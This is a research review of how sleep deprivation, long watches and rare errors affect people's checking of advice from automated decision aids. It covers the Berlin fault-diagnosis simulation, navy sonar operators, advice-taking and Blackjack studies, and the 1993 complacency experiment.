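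Restricted sleep is closer to most people's lives, but the difference between two amounts of sleep can take more than a week to show. In *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction*, people who had 5 or 6.5 hours a night got worse at the same rate in the first week. In the second week, lapses of attention increased about 2.5 times as fast in the 5-hour group.

Researchers also disagree about where participants should spend the nights of restricted sleep. Van Dongen (2003), in *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, points out that studies which found little or no harm from restriction had not kept people in the laboratory, so participants could have slept more than they were supposed to or taken caffeine. Dickinson and McElroy (2017), in *Bayesian versus Heuristic-Based Choice under Sleep Restriction and Suboptimal Times of Day*, let people stay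 at home and compensate as they liked, because tired people do that in ordinary life. Laboratory restriction is better for measuring the effect of sleep loss itself, while a home study measures the combined effect of sleep loss and whatever people do about it, which may be what an employer wants to know.

Dickinson and McElroy's participants slept 5 to 6 hours a night for one week and 8 to 9 for another, with a week of free sleep in between. The researchers used a questionnaire to identify each person's chronotype (morning type or evening type), then randomly assigned people of both types to sessions at 7:30 a.m. or 10 p.m. The hour was considered bad for evening types tested in the morning and morning types tested at night. Because the good-hour and bad-hour groups each included both session times, a general difference between morning and night was unlikely to be mistaken for an effect of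 the bad hour.

People who have just finished a real night shift are the most realistic participants, but the researcher did not assign them to the shift. They may differ from day workers in age, experience and tolerance of sleep loss, and those who cope worst have probably moved to other jobs. Their sleep history is also hard to establish. Dijk notes that when people go to bed in the early morning, as night workers often do, their sleep breaks up after a few hours. Researchers can instead simulate the shifts. *Working around the Clock* randomly assigned people to simulated day or night shifts, then tested them every two hours under constant conditions. Random assignment removes the problem of who chooses night work, but the simulated shifts do not include the real job.

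### Checking that people are sleepy

Sleep loss affects some people much more than others, so researchers need a manipulation check. In *The impact of sleep loss on sustained and transient attention*, people rated themselves as sleepier, reacted more slowly and had more lapses of attention after one night with 5 hours of sleep. Agreement between ratings and reactions is reassuring because the two measures can have different errors.

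The Psychomotor Vigilance Task measures sustained attention. A person responds as fast as possible to a signal that appears at unpredictable moments, and researchers usually count a reaction slower than half a second as a lapse. The task is very sensitive to sleep loss, but the result depends on the time of day. In *Uncovering Residual Effects of Chronic Sleep Loss on Human Performance*, Cohen, Wang and colleagues (2010) had people repeatedly sleep for 10 hours and then stay awake for almost 33. Harvard Gazette's *Chronic sleep loss degrades nighttime performance* (2010) reports that their reaction times were still relatively normal in the late afternoon and early evening. An experimenter who tested them at 6 p.m. might conclude that the deprivation had failed, even though they would do badly twelve hours later. The check should therefore come right before the main task, though slow reactions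 even then don't show that someone will misjudge a diagnosis.

The Karolinska Sleepiness Scale asks people how sleepy they feel, from 1 (extremely alert) through 5 (neither alert nor sleepy) to 9 (very sleepy and fighting sleep). In the navy study, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025), the average rating was 4.0 at 7 a.m., 4.1 at 6 p.m., 6.4 after midnight and about 8 the next morning. The older Stanford Sleepiness Scale has seven steps. Its descriptions mix sleepiness with concentration and mental fog, so someone who is drowsy but clear-headed may not find a step that fits.

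Ratings can also mislead because people get used to being tired. *Total sleep time, sleep efficiency, and next day subjective sleepiness* describes several restriction studies in which sleepiness jumped after the first short night and then rose only modestly. Lapses can keep increasing, as in *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003), where they rose steadily over seven days in people who had 3 hours in bed each night. Lo and colleagues' participants, however, did feel less alert with each short night. Time of day can also affect ratings. In *Differential Kinetics in Alteration and Recovery of Cognitive Processes*, a week of restriction raised sleepiness ratings in the morning but not significantly in the evening.

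People may also repeat their earlier sleepiness ratings. In the navy study, all but three of the ratings people gave after a session were identical to those they gave before it, though sessions typically lasted over an hour. Smith and colleagues conclude that time on task did not make people sleepier. That may be right, but people could also have repeated their earlier rating from memory.

Researchers use wrist actigraphy to check whether participants slept. A wristband records movement, and software infers sleep from long periods of stillness. This method can mistake lying still for sleep, and it may miss a very short nap. Smith and colleagues dropped 5 of their 41 participants because they could not confirm that those five had stayed awake. Dickinson and McElroy asked for a difference of two to four hours in nightly sleep between the two weeks but accepted anyone with a difference of at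 least one hour, so some of their "restricted" participants may have lost relatively little sleep.

The SAFTE model (Sleep, Activity, Fatigue and Task Effectiveness) turns a sleep record into a predicted alertness score from 0 to 100, based on time awake, sleep debt, the body clock and the grogginess that follows waking. A score below 70 indicates a high risk of errors due to fatigue. In the navy study, the average fell from 83 on the first morning to 58 on the second. Smith and colleagues call the score a physiological measure of fatigue, but the wristband measures only movement and the model calculates the rest. Anyone who stays up all night will get a low score, even if they cope unusually well, so the score is good evidence that people missed their sleep but weak evidence that any particular person was impaired.

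### Caffeine, expectations and practice

Smith and colleagues told participants that their data would be unusable if they took caffeine, nicotine or alcohol during the 24 hours, and asked regular users to cut down beforehand. A heavy coffee drinker who stops may have a withdrawal headache by evening, and the experimenter could mistake its effects for those of sleep loss. Cutting down gradually helps, as does recording each person's usual intake. Participants spent the afternoon away from the laboratory with instructions not to nap, and the researchers used the wristband to check whether they had.

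Sleep before the experiment also affects performance. In the study by Lo and colleagues, people who had spent a week on 6 hours in bed did worse during a later sleepless night than people who had been allowed 10. The difference was largest in the early morning and almost absent in the evening. A chronically tired person could therefore look well rested at the start of an experiment and then decline unusually fast. Researchers should monitor participants' sleep for at least several days beforehand.

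Participants know whether they have been up all night. Researchers can still withhold their expectations from participants and keep the people who score the results from knowing who slept. But a participant who knows she is exhausted may check the aid more carefully for that reason. People at work also know when they have missed a night's sleep, so this isn't necessarily a flaw, but results from a sleepless night may not apply to people who have slept badly for weeks. In Lee, Wang and colleagues' *Neurobehavioral performance in young adults living on a 28-h day* (2009), participants felt that their performance on the vigilance task improved over six weeks, although it declined. People who don't notice that they are getting worse have little reason to make an extra effort, so the compensation that Hockey's model predicts may be weaker in them.

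Practice can hide the harm from sleep loss, particularly when the tired session always comes last. The navy participants averaged 103 minutes on their first session with the aid and 73 minutes on their last. They may have become more skilled, or hurried so they could go to bed. Training people until they stop improving reduces the problem. Dickinson and McElroy also varied the order, so some people had their short nights in the first week and others in the third.

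Comparing each person with themselves helps a lot, because people differ consistently in how well they tolerate sleep loss. Van Dongen, Baynard and Maislin (2004), in *Systematic Interindividual Differences in Neurobehavioral Impairment from Sleep Loss*, describe earlier research in which people went without sleep on two occasions. Their reported losses of vigour on the two occasions correlated at 0.95. But each person meets an aid's first failure only once, so to study it the experimenter has to compare a tired group with a separate rested group, and needs more people to make up for individual differences.

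Researchers also have to keep participants safe, including on the way home. Lo and colleagues note that after 24 hours awake, people do as badly on a range of measures as when they are drunk. Smith and colleagues watched participants by webcam during the sessions and made sure a rested person drove them home. Participants in a home study keep driving and working while short of sleep, so researchers should probably screen out anyone whose job makes this dangerous. Staff recruited after a night shift also need transport, since the experiment keeps them up longer.

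### Choosing a task that shows the effect

A badly chosen task can make sleep loss look harmless. Harrison and Horne's review *The impact of sleep deprivation on decision making* (2000) argues that researchers had favoured simple tasks, which show the effects of sleep loss mostly because they are dull. Short-term deprivation did not affect performance on complex tasks with clear rules and a logical answer, apparently because people found them interesting and made an extra effort. Effort did not make up for lost sleep when people had to deal with the unexpected, find new solutions, revise a plan, ignore distractions or communicate well.

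Diagnosing a fault from a set of gauges is largely a matter of following rules, so by this account a tired operator should do it well. Sleep loss should impair the operator more when a reliable aid suddenly goes wrong, because the operator has to notice something unexpected and change plans. An experiment in which the aid was always right could therefore miss this harm completely.

Later evidence supports the contrast between dull and demanding tasks. Lo and colleagues found that people's speed on the vigilance task fell by about half between the first and second days of a period without sleep. On a memory task in which they compared each item with the one three places earlier, they kept about 90% of their accuracy. Dijk describes a brain-imaging experiment in which, during sleep deprivation, activity changed in more than 40 brain areas during a simple attention task but in only one during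 a complex memory task.

The reason is less certain. If extra effort protects demanding tasks, harder versions of the memory task should have held up better than easy ones, but Lo and colleagues found that difficulty made no clear difference. These memory tasks also contained nothing unexpected, so they don't test Harrison and Horne's claim about surprises.

Dickinson and McElroy's experiment comes closer. Its 119 participants saw a ball drawn from one of two columns, then chose a column for the next draw and won money if that ball was black. In easy rounds, the best choice was to stay with the same column after a black ball and switch after a white one. In hard rounds, that rule gave the wrong answer, and people had to work out what the first ball revealed about the columns. Sleepy people made more mistakes, particularly in the hard rounds. This is some evidence against the idea that logical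 tasks are safe from sleep loss, but the sleep loss here was mild and lasted a week, whereas Harrison and Horne were describing short-term deprivation.

Dickinson and McElroy also describe two earlier studies in which people short of sleep (awake for 22 to 24 hours in one study) gave less weight to new evidence relative to what they already knew. If this also happens with AI advice, sleep loss might make strong automation bias more common, because tired people would give more weight to the aid's good record than to the gauge they had just read.

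## What sleep-deprived people do with faulty advice

The Berlin laboratory that tested how rested students respond to an aid's first failure also ran its simulation at night, and the tired students did better. Of the 16 students who received the aid's first wrong diagnosis in the daytime, 7 followed it, compared with 1 of the 16 who received it in the early morning after more than 20 hours awake. But in other experiments, people who had missed a night's sleep relied more on poor advice, benefited less from an aid when hurried, or kept following a rule long after it had stopped working. The experiments differ in many ways, but the most promising explanation for the conflicting results is how easily people could check for errors.

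### The Berlin night experiment

The researchers trained 32 engineering students for four hours to diagnose faults in the life-support system by hand, and tested them on another day. Each student then worked two sessions a week apart, one from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and the other from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m. Half did the day session first. The students had to get up at 8 a.m. before each session, so they began the night session after 20 hours awake. Wristbands recorded whether they complied.

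Half of the students had an aid that only named the fault, while the other half had one that also carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed the diagnosis. Each session had five 40-minute blocks of six faults each. The students had the aid only in the middle three blocks.

The aid correctly diagnosed all 18 faults in the first session and the first 18 in the second. At the end of the second session's fourth block, it misdiagnosed an extra fault. Students who had started with the day session encountered this error at night, and the others encountered it during the day. By then every student had seen the aid make at least 36 correct diagnoses and no wrong ones, so the two groups had equal experience with it.

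| | Day | Night |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sleepiness rating (1 to 7) | 2.44 | 4.67 |
| Mean reaction time on the vigilance task | 293 ms | 309 ms |
| Necessary readings opened before the repair order | 92% | 97% |
| Time from alarm to first repair order, with the aid | 19.6 s | 22.7 s |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The type of aid made no difference to checking or to the number of students who followed the wrong diagnosis. The students could have taken three seconds longer at night partly because they were sluggish, though their simple reactions were only 16 milliseconds slower. The click log is therefore better evidence of care than the extra time.

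If a typical diagnosis takes three readings, 18 diagnoses take 54, and the log shows that the average student left about four of them unopened in the daytime and one or two at night. A few students did most of the skipping, so this small difference could still account for the drop from seven errors to one. Among the 16 who met the wrong diagnosis in the daytime, the seven who followed it had opened an average of 75.5% of the necessary readings, and the nine who caught it had opened 94.9%. For the wrong diagnosis itself, the figures were 61.5% and 100%. The seven had also checked less and less as the session went on, while the nine stayed careful. In the laboratory's experiment with 56 rested students, by contrast, most of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened everything. The night result therefore mainly concerns errors missed because of skipped checks, which extra care can prevent.

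The drop in checking seems to have occurred only among students who were rested and already knew the aid well. The 16 students who met the error in the daytime, in their second session, opened roughly 87% of the necessary readings in that session, while the daytime average for all 32 students was 92%. The other 16, whose daytime session came first, must therefore have opened about 97%, the same share as students opened at night. The group that checked less in the daytime had checked at least 94% of the readings in their night session a week earlier. Sleep loss may not have made anyone more careful than a newcomer to the aid, but it may have kept experienced users from relaxing. This is a rough calculation, and the researchers' own analysis of checking did not include the order of the sessions.

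Being careful at night took the students more effort, by their own ratings, and left them slower to click on the communication icon as the session went on, even while the aid was helping them. In the daytime, they had clicked on the icon faster with the aid than without it. Their main task hardly suffered at night, since with the aid they identified more than 98% of faults correctly both day and night. They were also no worse at recording the carbon dioxide level on time. This is close to what the compensatory control model predicts for people who treat checking as part of the main task.

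Students with the more automated aid dealt with faults as quickly at night as in the daytime, but they were considerably slower at night when they had to work by hand again in the last block. Students with the less automated aid were slower at night when they first got it, then improved, and had no extra trouble going back to manual work. Both groups had been awake equally long by the last block, so the difference probably comes from how much of the repair the aid had taken over. A tired operator with a highly automated aid may therefore check its diagnoses well but still be slow to fix faults by hand if it shuts down.

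### Why the Berlin students may have checked so well

The experiment's design made careful checking likely. The researchers again warned the students that the aid could err and told them to check each diagnosis. Checking was also easy, because a few clicks brought up readings that clearly contradicted the wrong diagnosis. It would have taken far more effort if a student had forgotten what a normal flow looked like or had to search for it in a manual.

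The workload was low as well. Apart from two small secondary tasks, a student was busy for about 8 of the 40 minutes in an aided block, dealing with six faults that each included a one-minute repair. The researchers suggest that students may have checked partly to stay active and fight off sleep. If so, the extra checking might disappear in a control room where three alarms sound at once, because the operator would already be busy.

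The Berlin students' impairment was fairly mild too. Their reactions on the vigilance test were only about 5% slower at night, a much smaller change than Lo and colleagues found after a night without sleep. But the students were probably more tired when the aid failed than this figure suggests. They took the test before the first block, and the wrong diagnosis came more than two and a half hours later, when their sleepiness ratings had risen considerably.

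In the laboratory's experiments with rested students who had never seen the aid fail, between 14% and 43% followed its first wrong diagnosis, depending on the experiment. The daytime group, at 7 in 16, was at the top of this range, and the night group, at 1 in 16, was only slightly below the bottom. The researchers found the difference between day and night significant, but the two groups differed by only six people. A night without sleep probably did not make these students more gullible. It may have made them much less gullible, but this is less certain.

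The result also seems to conflict with Harrison and Horne's review, *The impact of sleep deprivation on decision making*, which suggests that tired people should handle surprises badly. A reliable aid's first failure is such a surprise, yet 15 of the 16 tired students dealt with it, probably because they didn't need to expect it. A student who follows the rule "open every relevant gauge before ordering a repair" will come across the contradiction even if she suspects nothing. Following such a rule is the kind of work that, according to the review, people can still do after short-term sleep loss. Tired people might do much worse with an error that their usual routine would not expose, such as a fault in a gauge they had learned to rely on.

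### Sonar operators through a sleepless night

Smith and colleagues tested military personnel on a task from their own job, searching sonar images of the sea floor for threats. The 36 people in the analysis had formal training in this task. In each session they scrolled through a long image that contained ten targets, five of them of the type that mattered most. An automatic system circled objects that might be of that type, and the participants accepted or rejected each circle. They also marked objects themselves and rated their confidence in each decision from 1 to 5. The system missed some targets and circled some harmless objects. The researchers held its error rate constant but kept the figure secret for security reasons.

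Everyone worked four sessions, at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day. They worked without automatic circles in one of the first two sessions and with them in the other three.

| | Rested, with the aid | 12:30 a.m. | 7 a.m. next day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False cues accepted (misuse) | 26.8% | 21.2% | 23.1% |
| Correct cues rejected (disuse) | 21.7% | 17.4% | 19.4% |
| Metacognitive sensitivity | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
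| Confidence in false alarms (1 to 5) | 2.11 | 2.19 | 2.46 |
| Trust in the cues (1 to 7) | 3.40 | 3.20 | 2.91 |

Misuse did not rise, which again contradicts the idea that tired people simply defer to the machine, but the evidence that it stayed the same is weak. Smith and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For misuse, the Bayes factor was 1.01, so the data fit "change" and "no change" about equally well. For disuse, the data favoured "no change" by almost ten to one, which is much stronger evidence that tired operators were no more likely to reject correct cues.

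Practice makes the misuse figures harder to interpret. People who had the aid in their first session accepted 30.9% of its false cues, while those who first had it at 6 p.m., after a session of unaided searching, accepted 22.7%. This difference is uncertain, but it suggests that part of the apparent improvement after the rested sessions came from learning the task. Compared with the rate among people who had already had one session of practice, misuse stayed about the same through the night. Further practice could also have hidden a harmful effect of sleep loss, because practice and time awake increased together.

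The experiment also does not show that the aid protected tired operators, because nobody searched without it after midnight for comparison. The aid made little difference when operators were alert. They found 79.4% of the main targets with it and 78.7% without it. Smith and colleagues report that in their earlier study, operators without an aid also kept up their performance through a sleepless night. They think expertise and learning explain the steady results better than the aid does.

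People's judgement of their own decisions held up less well. Metacognitive sensitivity can be read as the chance that a randomly chosen correct decision has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one by the same person, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5. Sensitivity fell from 0.75 to 0.70, so the operators' ratings lost about a fifth of their advantage over guessing. Their confidence in correct detections stayed about the same, but they became more confident in their false alarms.

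In the real job, these confidence ratings help decide which vessels or vehicles go to confirm or destroy the object, so an overconfident false alarm can send people out for nothing. However, the false alarms in this experiment included both false cues that the operator accepted and rocks that she marked herself. The result therefore shows that tired operators were surer of their false alarms overall, but not that they were surer of the ones the machine suggested. The researchers had made no prediction about confidence, and the evidence for the change was moderate, so another study should repeat the test before anyone relies on the result.

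The operators' trust fell during the night, but their use of the cues barely changed. As in the Berlin experiment with an early failure, trust ratings were a poor guide to what people did. Smith and colleagues attribute the fall in trust mainly to fatigue, partly because ratings of familiarity with the system did not change. But the operators also saw more false cues with each session, which could have lowered their trust regardless of fatigue.

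### Advice that nobody can check

In an experiment reported in *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* (2016), Häusser, Leder and colleagues found that sleep-deprived people relied more on advice than rested people did. Of the 96 students, 46 stayed awake for 24 hours and took the test at 8 a.m., while 50 slept normally and took it at 10 a.m. For each of 30 pairs of European cities, such as Dublin and Helsinki, they estimated the flight distance, saw an adviser's estimate, and then gave a final one.

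The researchers constructed the advisers' estimates but presented them as coming from two people who had done the task earlier, one ranked 7th of 100 for accuracy and the other 52nd. The better adviser's estimates were wrong by 16% on average and the mediocre adviser's by 55%, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Before each final estimate, the students learned which adviser they were hearing from.

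| | Rested | Sleep-deprived |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight given to the better adviser | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Weight given to the mediocre adviser | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Average error of first estimates | 45.5% | 51.7% |
| Average error of final estimates, better adviser | 23.6% | 23.0% |

Suppose a student guesses 1,000 km and the mediocre adviser says 1,500 km. A typical rested student would move to 1,110 km, and a typical sleep-deprived student to 1,170 km. The difference between the groups was clear for the mediocre adviser but not statistically significant for the better one. So the sleep-deprived students gave extra weight mainly to the worse adviser's advice, although they knew who was giving it.

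This may not have been a mistake. The sleep-deprived students' own estimates were off by about 52%, so the mediocre adviser was hardly worse than they were. When two people are equally inaccurate and their errors are independent, the average of their estimates is usually better than either one, which would justify a weight near 0.5. Both groups gave the mediocre adviser less than that. His advice reduced the average error by 4.7 percentage points for the sleep-deprived students and 8.3 for the rested ones, but this difference could be due to chance.

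Relying on the better adviser clearly helped. The sleep-deprived students reduced their error by 26.9 points, compared with 19.9 for the others, and ended up just as accurate. When tired people can't check the advice, it is sensible for them to make up for a worse first guess by relying more on a good source. The danger is that they may rely just as much on a poor one.

Häusser and colleagues suggest two reasons for the extra reliance, though the study measured neither. Tired people may be less confident in their own judgement, or they may have less self-control, which would make them easier to influence. The navy results fit poorly with a general loss of confidence, since tired operators stayed as confident in their correct detections and became more confident in their errors. But estimating a distance from memory is a very different task, and a student who can't picture the map may well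 feel less sure at 8 a.m. after a night awake.

The researchers expect a larger effect when the adviser is in the room or gives a direct recommendation, because ignoring a person can feel rude. People may feel less of this pressure from a machine. The students believed their advice came from other people, so the result could partly reflect politeness or conformity that a fault message would not prompt.

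### One second to use the advice

Even correct advice takes time to read and apply. In *Effects of sleep deprivation on decisional support utilisation*, Fraser, Conduit and Phillips (2013) had 19 people play computerised Blackjack both when rested and when sleep-deprived. In Blackjack, players draw cards to get as close as possible to 21 without going over. Participants had one or four seconds to respond, the risk was low or high, and in some games they could get advice from the computer. The researchers used bet size as a sign of confidence.

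People were less able to use the advice under time pressure when they were sleep-deprived. They had one second to look at the cards, read the recommendation and decide whether to follow it, and sleep loss may slow each of these steps. *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation* offers some support for this. In this experiment, 40 people stayed awake for 40 hours. The study analysed their choices with a diffusion model, which assumes that people gather evidence bit by bit until they have enough to decide. After the sleepless night, people gathered evidence more slowly on the harder task. Someone who gathers evidence slowly may still be able to decide within four seconds but not within one.

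The Blackjack players also did not bet significantly less when they were sleep-deprived, although they bet less when the game was faster or riskier. They seem to have adjusted their confidence to the difficulty of the game but not to their own lack of sleep. This is consistent with the navy result, in which tired operators became more confident in their false alarms. With only 19 people, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest drop in betting.

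Fraser and colleagues tested whether tired people can benefit from advice, not whether they catch its errors. A person who has no time to read a recommendation is unaffected by it, whether it is good or bad. The study's result therefore complicates the idea that tired people automatically accept the machine's answer when they can't think for themselves. Accepting an answer also takes some thought, except when the machine carries it out automatically if no one objects.

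### When a learned rule stops working

A user whose aid has been right all night learns to accept its advice, and has to unlearn this when the aid begins to fail. *Feedback Blunting* (2015) reports a Washington State University experiment on whether sleep-deprived people can make this kind of change, using a task that involved no advice. The 26 participants lived in a laboratory for six days, and 13 of them went 62 hours without sleep. Everyone did the task when rested at the start, again after two nights in which only the control group slept, and again after two nights of recovery.

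In the task, people saw one number at a time and had less than a second to respond or hold back. They had to learn which numbers to respond to by winning and losing pretend money. Once they had made progress, the researchers reversed the rule without telling them, so they now had to hold back on all the numbers they should have responded to before, and respond to the rest.

Rested people adapted to the reversed rule within 8 to 16 numbers, according to the university's article on the study, *Breakthrough study links sleep loss, decision disasters*. The sleep-deprived group still had almost no success after 40. They had also struggled to learn the original rule. Lapses of attention did not explain their failure to adapt, and they did not do significantly worse on a separate test of working memory.

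The researchers also measured how well people's skin conducted electricity, which changes with sweating and so reflects emotional reactions. The sleep-deprived group reacted more weakly to wins and losses. *Feedback Blunting* suggests that these people may have registered an error without feeling its importance, or without connecting it to the choice that caused it. *Temporary amnesia from sleep loss*, a later theoretical paper, develops the second idea by comparing sleep-deprived people to patients with amnesia, who also have trouble linking a choice to its outcome and using that link in later choices.

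Sixty-two hours is far longer than any ordinary night shift, but weaker forms of the problem may appear sooner. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making*, kept 37 male students awake for 36 hours and had them play a gambling game with dice. The students could still use positive feedback, but they became worse at using negative feedback. They also shifted towards riskier choices, and many of the effects of sleep loss appeared after only 15 or 20 hours. If the same holds when people use an aid, a tired person might keep learning to trust it from its successes while learning too little from its failures.

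The Berlin night experiment could not test this, because the aid's only error was its last diagnosis, so the students never had to change how they treated the aid afterwards. They needed to notice one contradiction, which the gauges showed before they acted. It is unknown whether an early failure at five in the morning would protect people against later ones, as it did for rested students in Berlin, and the Washington State results give some reason to doubt it. An experimenter could find out by letting the aid fail early in a night session and again near the end.

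### Whether the cost of checking explains the conflict

These results would fit together fairly well if tired people check advice more when checking is easy and rely on it when checking is hard or impossible.

| Experiment | What people could check before deciding | What sleep-deprived people did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Berlin simulation | Gauges that clearly showed the answer, one click each | Checked slightly more and followed fewer wrong diagnoses |
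| Smith and colleagues | A sonar image, on the screen but hard to interpret | Showed no clear change in misuse |
| Häusser and colleagues | Nothing except their own memory | Gave more weight to advice, mainly the mediocre adviser's |
| Fraser and colleagues | Their cards, within one or four seconds | Used advice less well under time pressure |
| *Feedback Blunting* | Nothing, since only the outcome showed the rule | Failed to adapt when the rule changed |

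The most useful comparison is between the Berlin students and the students who estimated distances. Both groups had been awake for 20 to 24 hours and worked in the early morning, so the amount of sleep loss can't explain why the Berlin students became more careful with advice and the others more accepting. The difference may come from what the students could do with extra effort. The Berlin students could check another gauge, but no amount of effort would reveal how far Dublin is from Helsinki, so a student who wanted to be accurate in the distance task could only decide how much to trust the adviser.

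Some further support comes from earlier research on fault management, in which sleep-deprived operators monitoring a system without a decision aid tended to sample less information than rested ones. The Berlin researchers had thought that something similar might happen with their aids. But a diagnosis from an aid narrows the search from the whole system to the few readings that would confirm or refute it. An aid that proposes a specific answer may therefore reduce the work of checking enough for a tired person to keep doing it.

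Two results do not fully fit this explanation. The sonar operators could look at an object again with very little effort, but there is no sign that they became more careful about false cues. Perhaps looking again didn't help because the image was ambiguous. Even when rested, they could tell targets from other objects only a little better than by guessing. If so, a check has to be informative as well as easy. The Blackjack result fits only partly, because people who had too little time to check did not simply follow the advice. That part of the explanation probably applies only when accepting advice is itself easy.

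The strongest contrary evidence comes from people who slept too little rather than not at all. Lim (2025), in *The Relationship Between Sleep Loss and Decision Making*, a thesis based on three studies, reports that people who slept less than seven hours a night became less likely to seek more information, even when it might have improved their judgement. They also relied less on new evidence and on what they had already learned. *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating* offers a possible reason: people on restricted sleep put less effort into combining feedback over time and prefer choices with an immediate reward, which for an operator would mean silencing the alarm.

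These people might skip even an easy check, perhaps because they don't notice how impaired they are. If this is the crucial difference between them and people who have just stayed up all night, then taking extra care depends more on noticing one's own tiredness than on how much effort a check takes.

Other differences between the experiments could also explain their results. The Berlin advice came from a machine, while the advice in the distance task supposedly came from people. The Berlin students were told that the aid was highly reliable and that they should check it. The other students knew their advisers' ranks but were not told to check the advice. Students estimating a distance could also move part of the way towards the advice, whereas ordering a repair is all or nothing. A slight increase in reliance would therefore appear at once in the distance task but might never appear in the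 Berlin one.

No experiment seems to have varied both sleep loss and how much time or effort checking takes. The Berlin simulation would suit such a test well. Some students could open each gauge with one click, as before, while others would have to wait 15 seconds for each reading or find it in menus. Half of each group would work rested and half after a night awake, with the same wrong diagnosis at the end. Rested students would probably check less when checking took longer, so the important result is whether the tired students' checking fell by more.

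If the explanation is right, tired students should check at least as much as rested ones when checking takes a click, and less when it takes a long wait. If they are simply more cautious, they should check more in both cases. If they are checking to stay awake, more demanding secondary tasks should remove the extra checking, even when each reading is one click away.

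## Long sessions, rare errors and heavy workload

Rested people miss errors too. The seven Berlin students who followed the wrong diagnosis in the daytime were rested, but they had opened fewer and fewer readings as the session went on. They may have been tiring of the task, or they may have learned that the aid was always right. A click log would show the same decline either way. A break should help a tired student, but one who has learned to trust the aid could go on skipping checks after it.

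### Why people miss rare errors

The longer people watch for something that seldom happens, the more likely they are to miss it, a decline called the vigilance decrement. During the Second World War, British radar operators missed more signs of enemy submarines after about half an hour on watch. Researchers have since found the same decline in people who watch for network intrusions, supervise semi-automated trains or monitor industrial plants.

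One explanation is that watching is tiring, and another is that it is dull, so people's thoughts drift. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, describe a simulator study in which researchers asked pilots at set moments what they were thinking about. Pilots with more automation and nothing to do tended to think about unrelated matters instead of planning the flight. People's minds also wander more as time on task increases and when signals are rare. Gouraud and colleagues leave open whether people stop monitoring because their minds wander, or their minds wander because they have already decided the system needs no monitoring.

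The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), annotators missed fewer targets and raised more false alarms as targets became more common. In one experiment, individuals missed more than half of the targets when 10% of the items contained one.

Adding more annotators did not solve this problem, because a majority vote only reduces misses when each person catches more than half of the targets. If three people judge independently and each misses 30% of targets, their majority vote misses 22%. If each misses 55%, the vote misses 57%. An organisation that adds reviewers to catch an AI system's rare errors should therefore probably let any one of them stop the output. Two independent reviewers who each miss 55% of errors would then both miss only 30%, though they would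 also stop more good output.

People can miss more rare errors without being tired or careless. In signal detection theory, the best threshold for rejecting advice (c) depends on how often the advice is wrong. If p is the share of wrong advice, the best threshold is:

c = (1 ÷ d′) × ln[((1 − p) ÷ p) × (harm of a needless rejection ÷ harm of a missed error)]

The table shows the share of errors a reviewer would miss if her ability to tell good advice from bad stayed constant, with a d′ of 1.5, and she set her threshold perfectly.

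| Share of advice that is wrong | Misuse if both mistakes do equal harm | Misuse if a missed error does ten times as much harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 23% | 1% |
| 10% | 76% | 21% |
| 1% | 99% | 78% |

Real people don't set their thresholds this exactly, but a reviewer who misses most of the errors in a very reliable system may still be responding sensibly to how rare they are. The calculation assumes that she has only her suspicion to go on. If she could check the advice with one click on a gauge, she has much less excuse for accepting it without checking.

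People who check the work of a highly reliable AI wait a long time between errors. Suppose a clerk checks 200 AI-drafted letters a day. If 10% contain an error, there are about 20 for her to catch. If only 0.5% do, she can expect one a day, and it may come at four in the afternoon after 180 good letters. She might miss 20% of the errors in the first case and 60% in the second. The better AI would still be safer overall, because she would miss an average of 0.6 errors a day instead of four. The danger is that her employer sees how well she caught errors with the worse AI and counts on her to do as well with the better one.

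### The 1993 experiment on complacency

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Their 40 participants, who were not pilots, worked on a simple flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a moving target by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. Sometimes the routine failed to detect a malfunction, and the participant had to notice it and step in. These errors were missed detections, unlike the wrong diagnoses in Berlin, and a participant who also missed the malfunction made an omission error.

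For some participants, the routine caught the same share of malfunctions throughout, either low or high. For others, its reliability switched between low and high every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes under automation, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose routine had changing reliability. According to Gouraud and colleagues, participants caught more than 70% of malfunctions when they monitored the systems without the routine. They caught considerably fewer when the routine took over and they also had the other two tasks. When supervising the routine was their only job, they caught its failures very efficiently, however reliable it was.

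Tiredness alone cannot explain this, because both groups had worked equally long on the same tasks and the people whose automation had constant reliability still did worse. Boredom is also unlikely to be the main cause, since people did not do worst when they had nothing to do but watch. A better explanation is that tracking and fuel management took up their attention, and they had little reason to check a routine that always behaved the same way. Changing reliability may also have kept people more alert, and the comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of lower trust.

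Merritt and colleagues describe another study in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable. Even then, they detected fewer than people who did the task by hand.

Real operators may meet a single failure in months of work. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), the automation failed once, and more participants noticed the failure when it happened in the first 10 minutes of a 30-minute session than in the last 10. This decline occurred in a simple monitoring task and in a complex one that people combined with other work. People who had only the complex monitoring task noticed the failure equally often early and late, perhaps because the task kept them interested and no other work competed for their attention.

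No participant in this experiment could have learned from an earlier failure. But people who encountered the failure late had also seen the automation work properly for longer, so we cannot tell whether they were more tired or more trusting.

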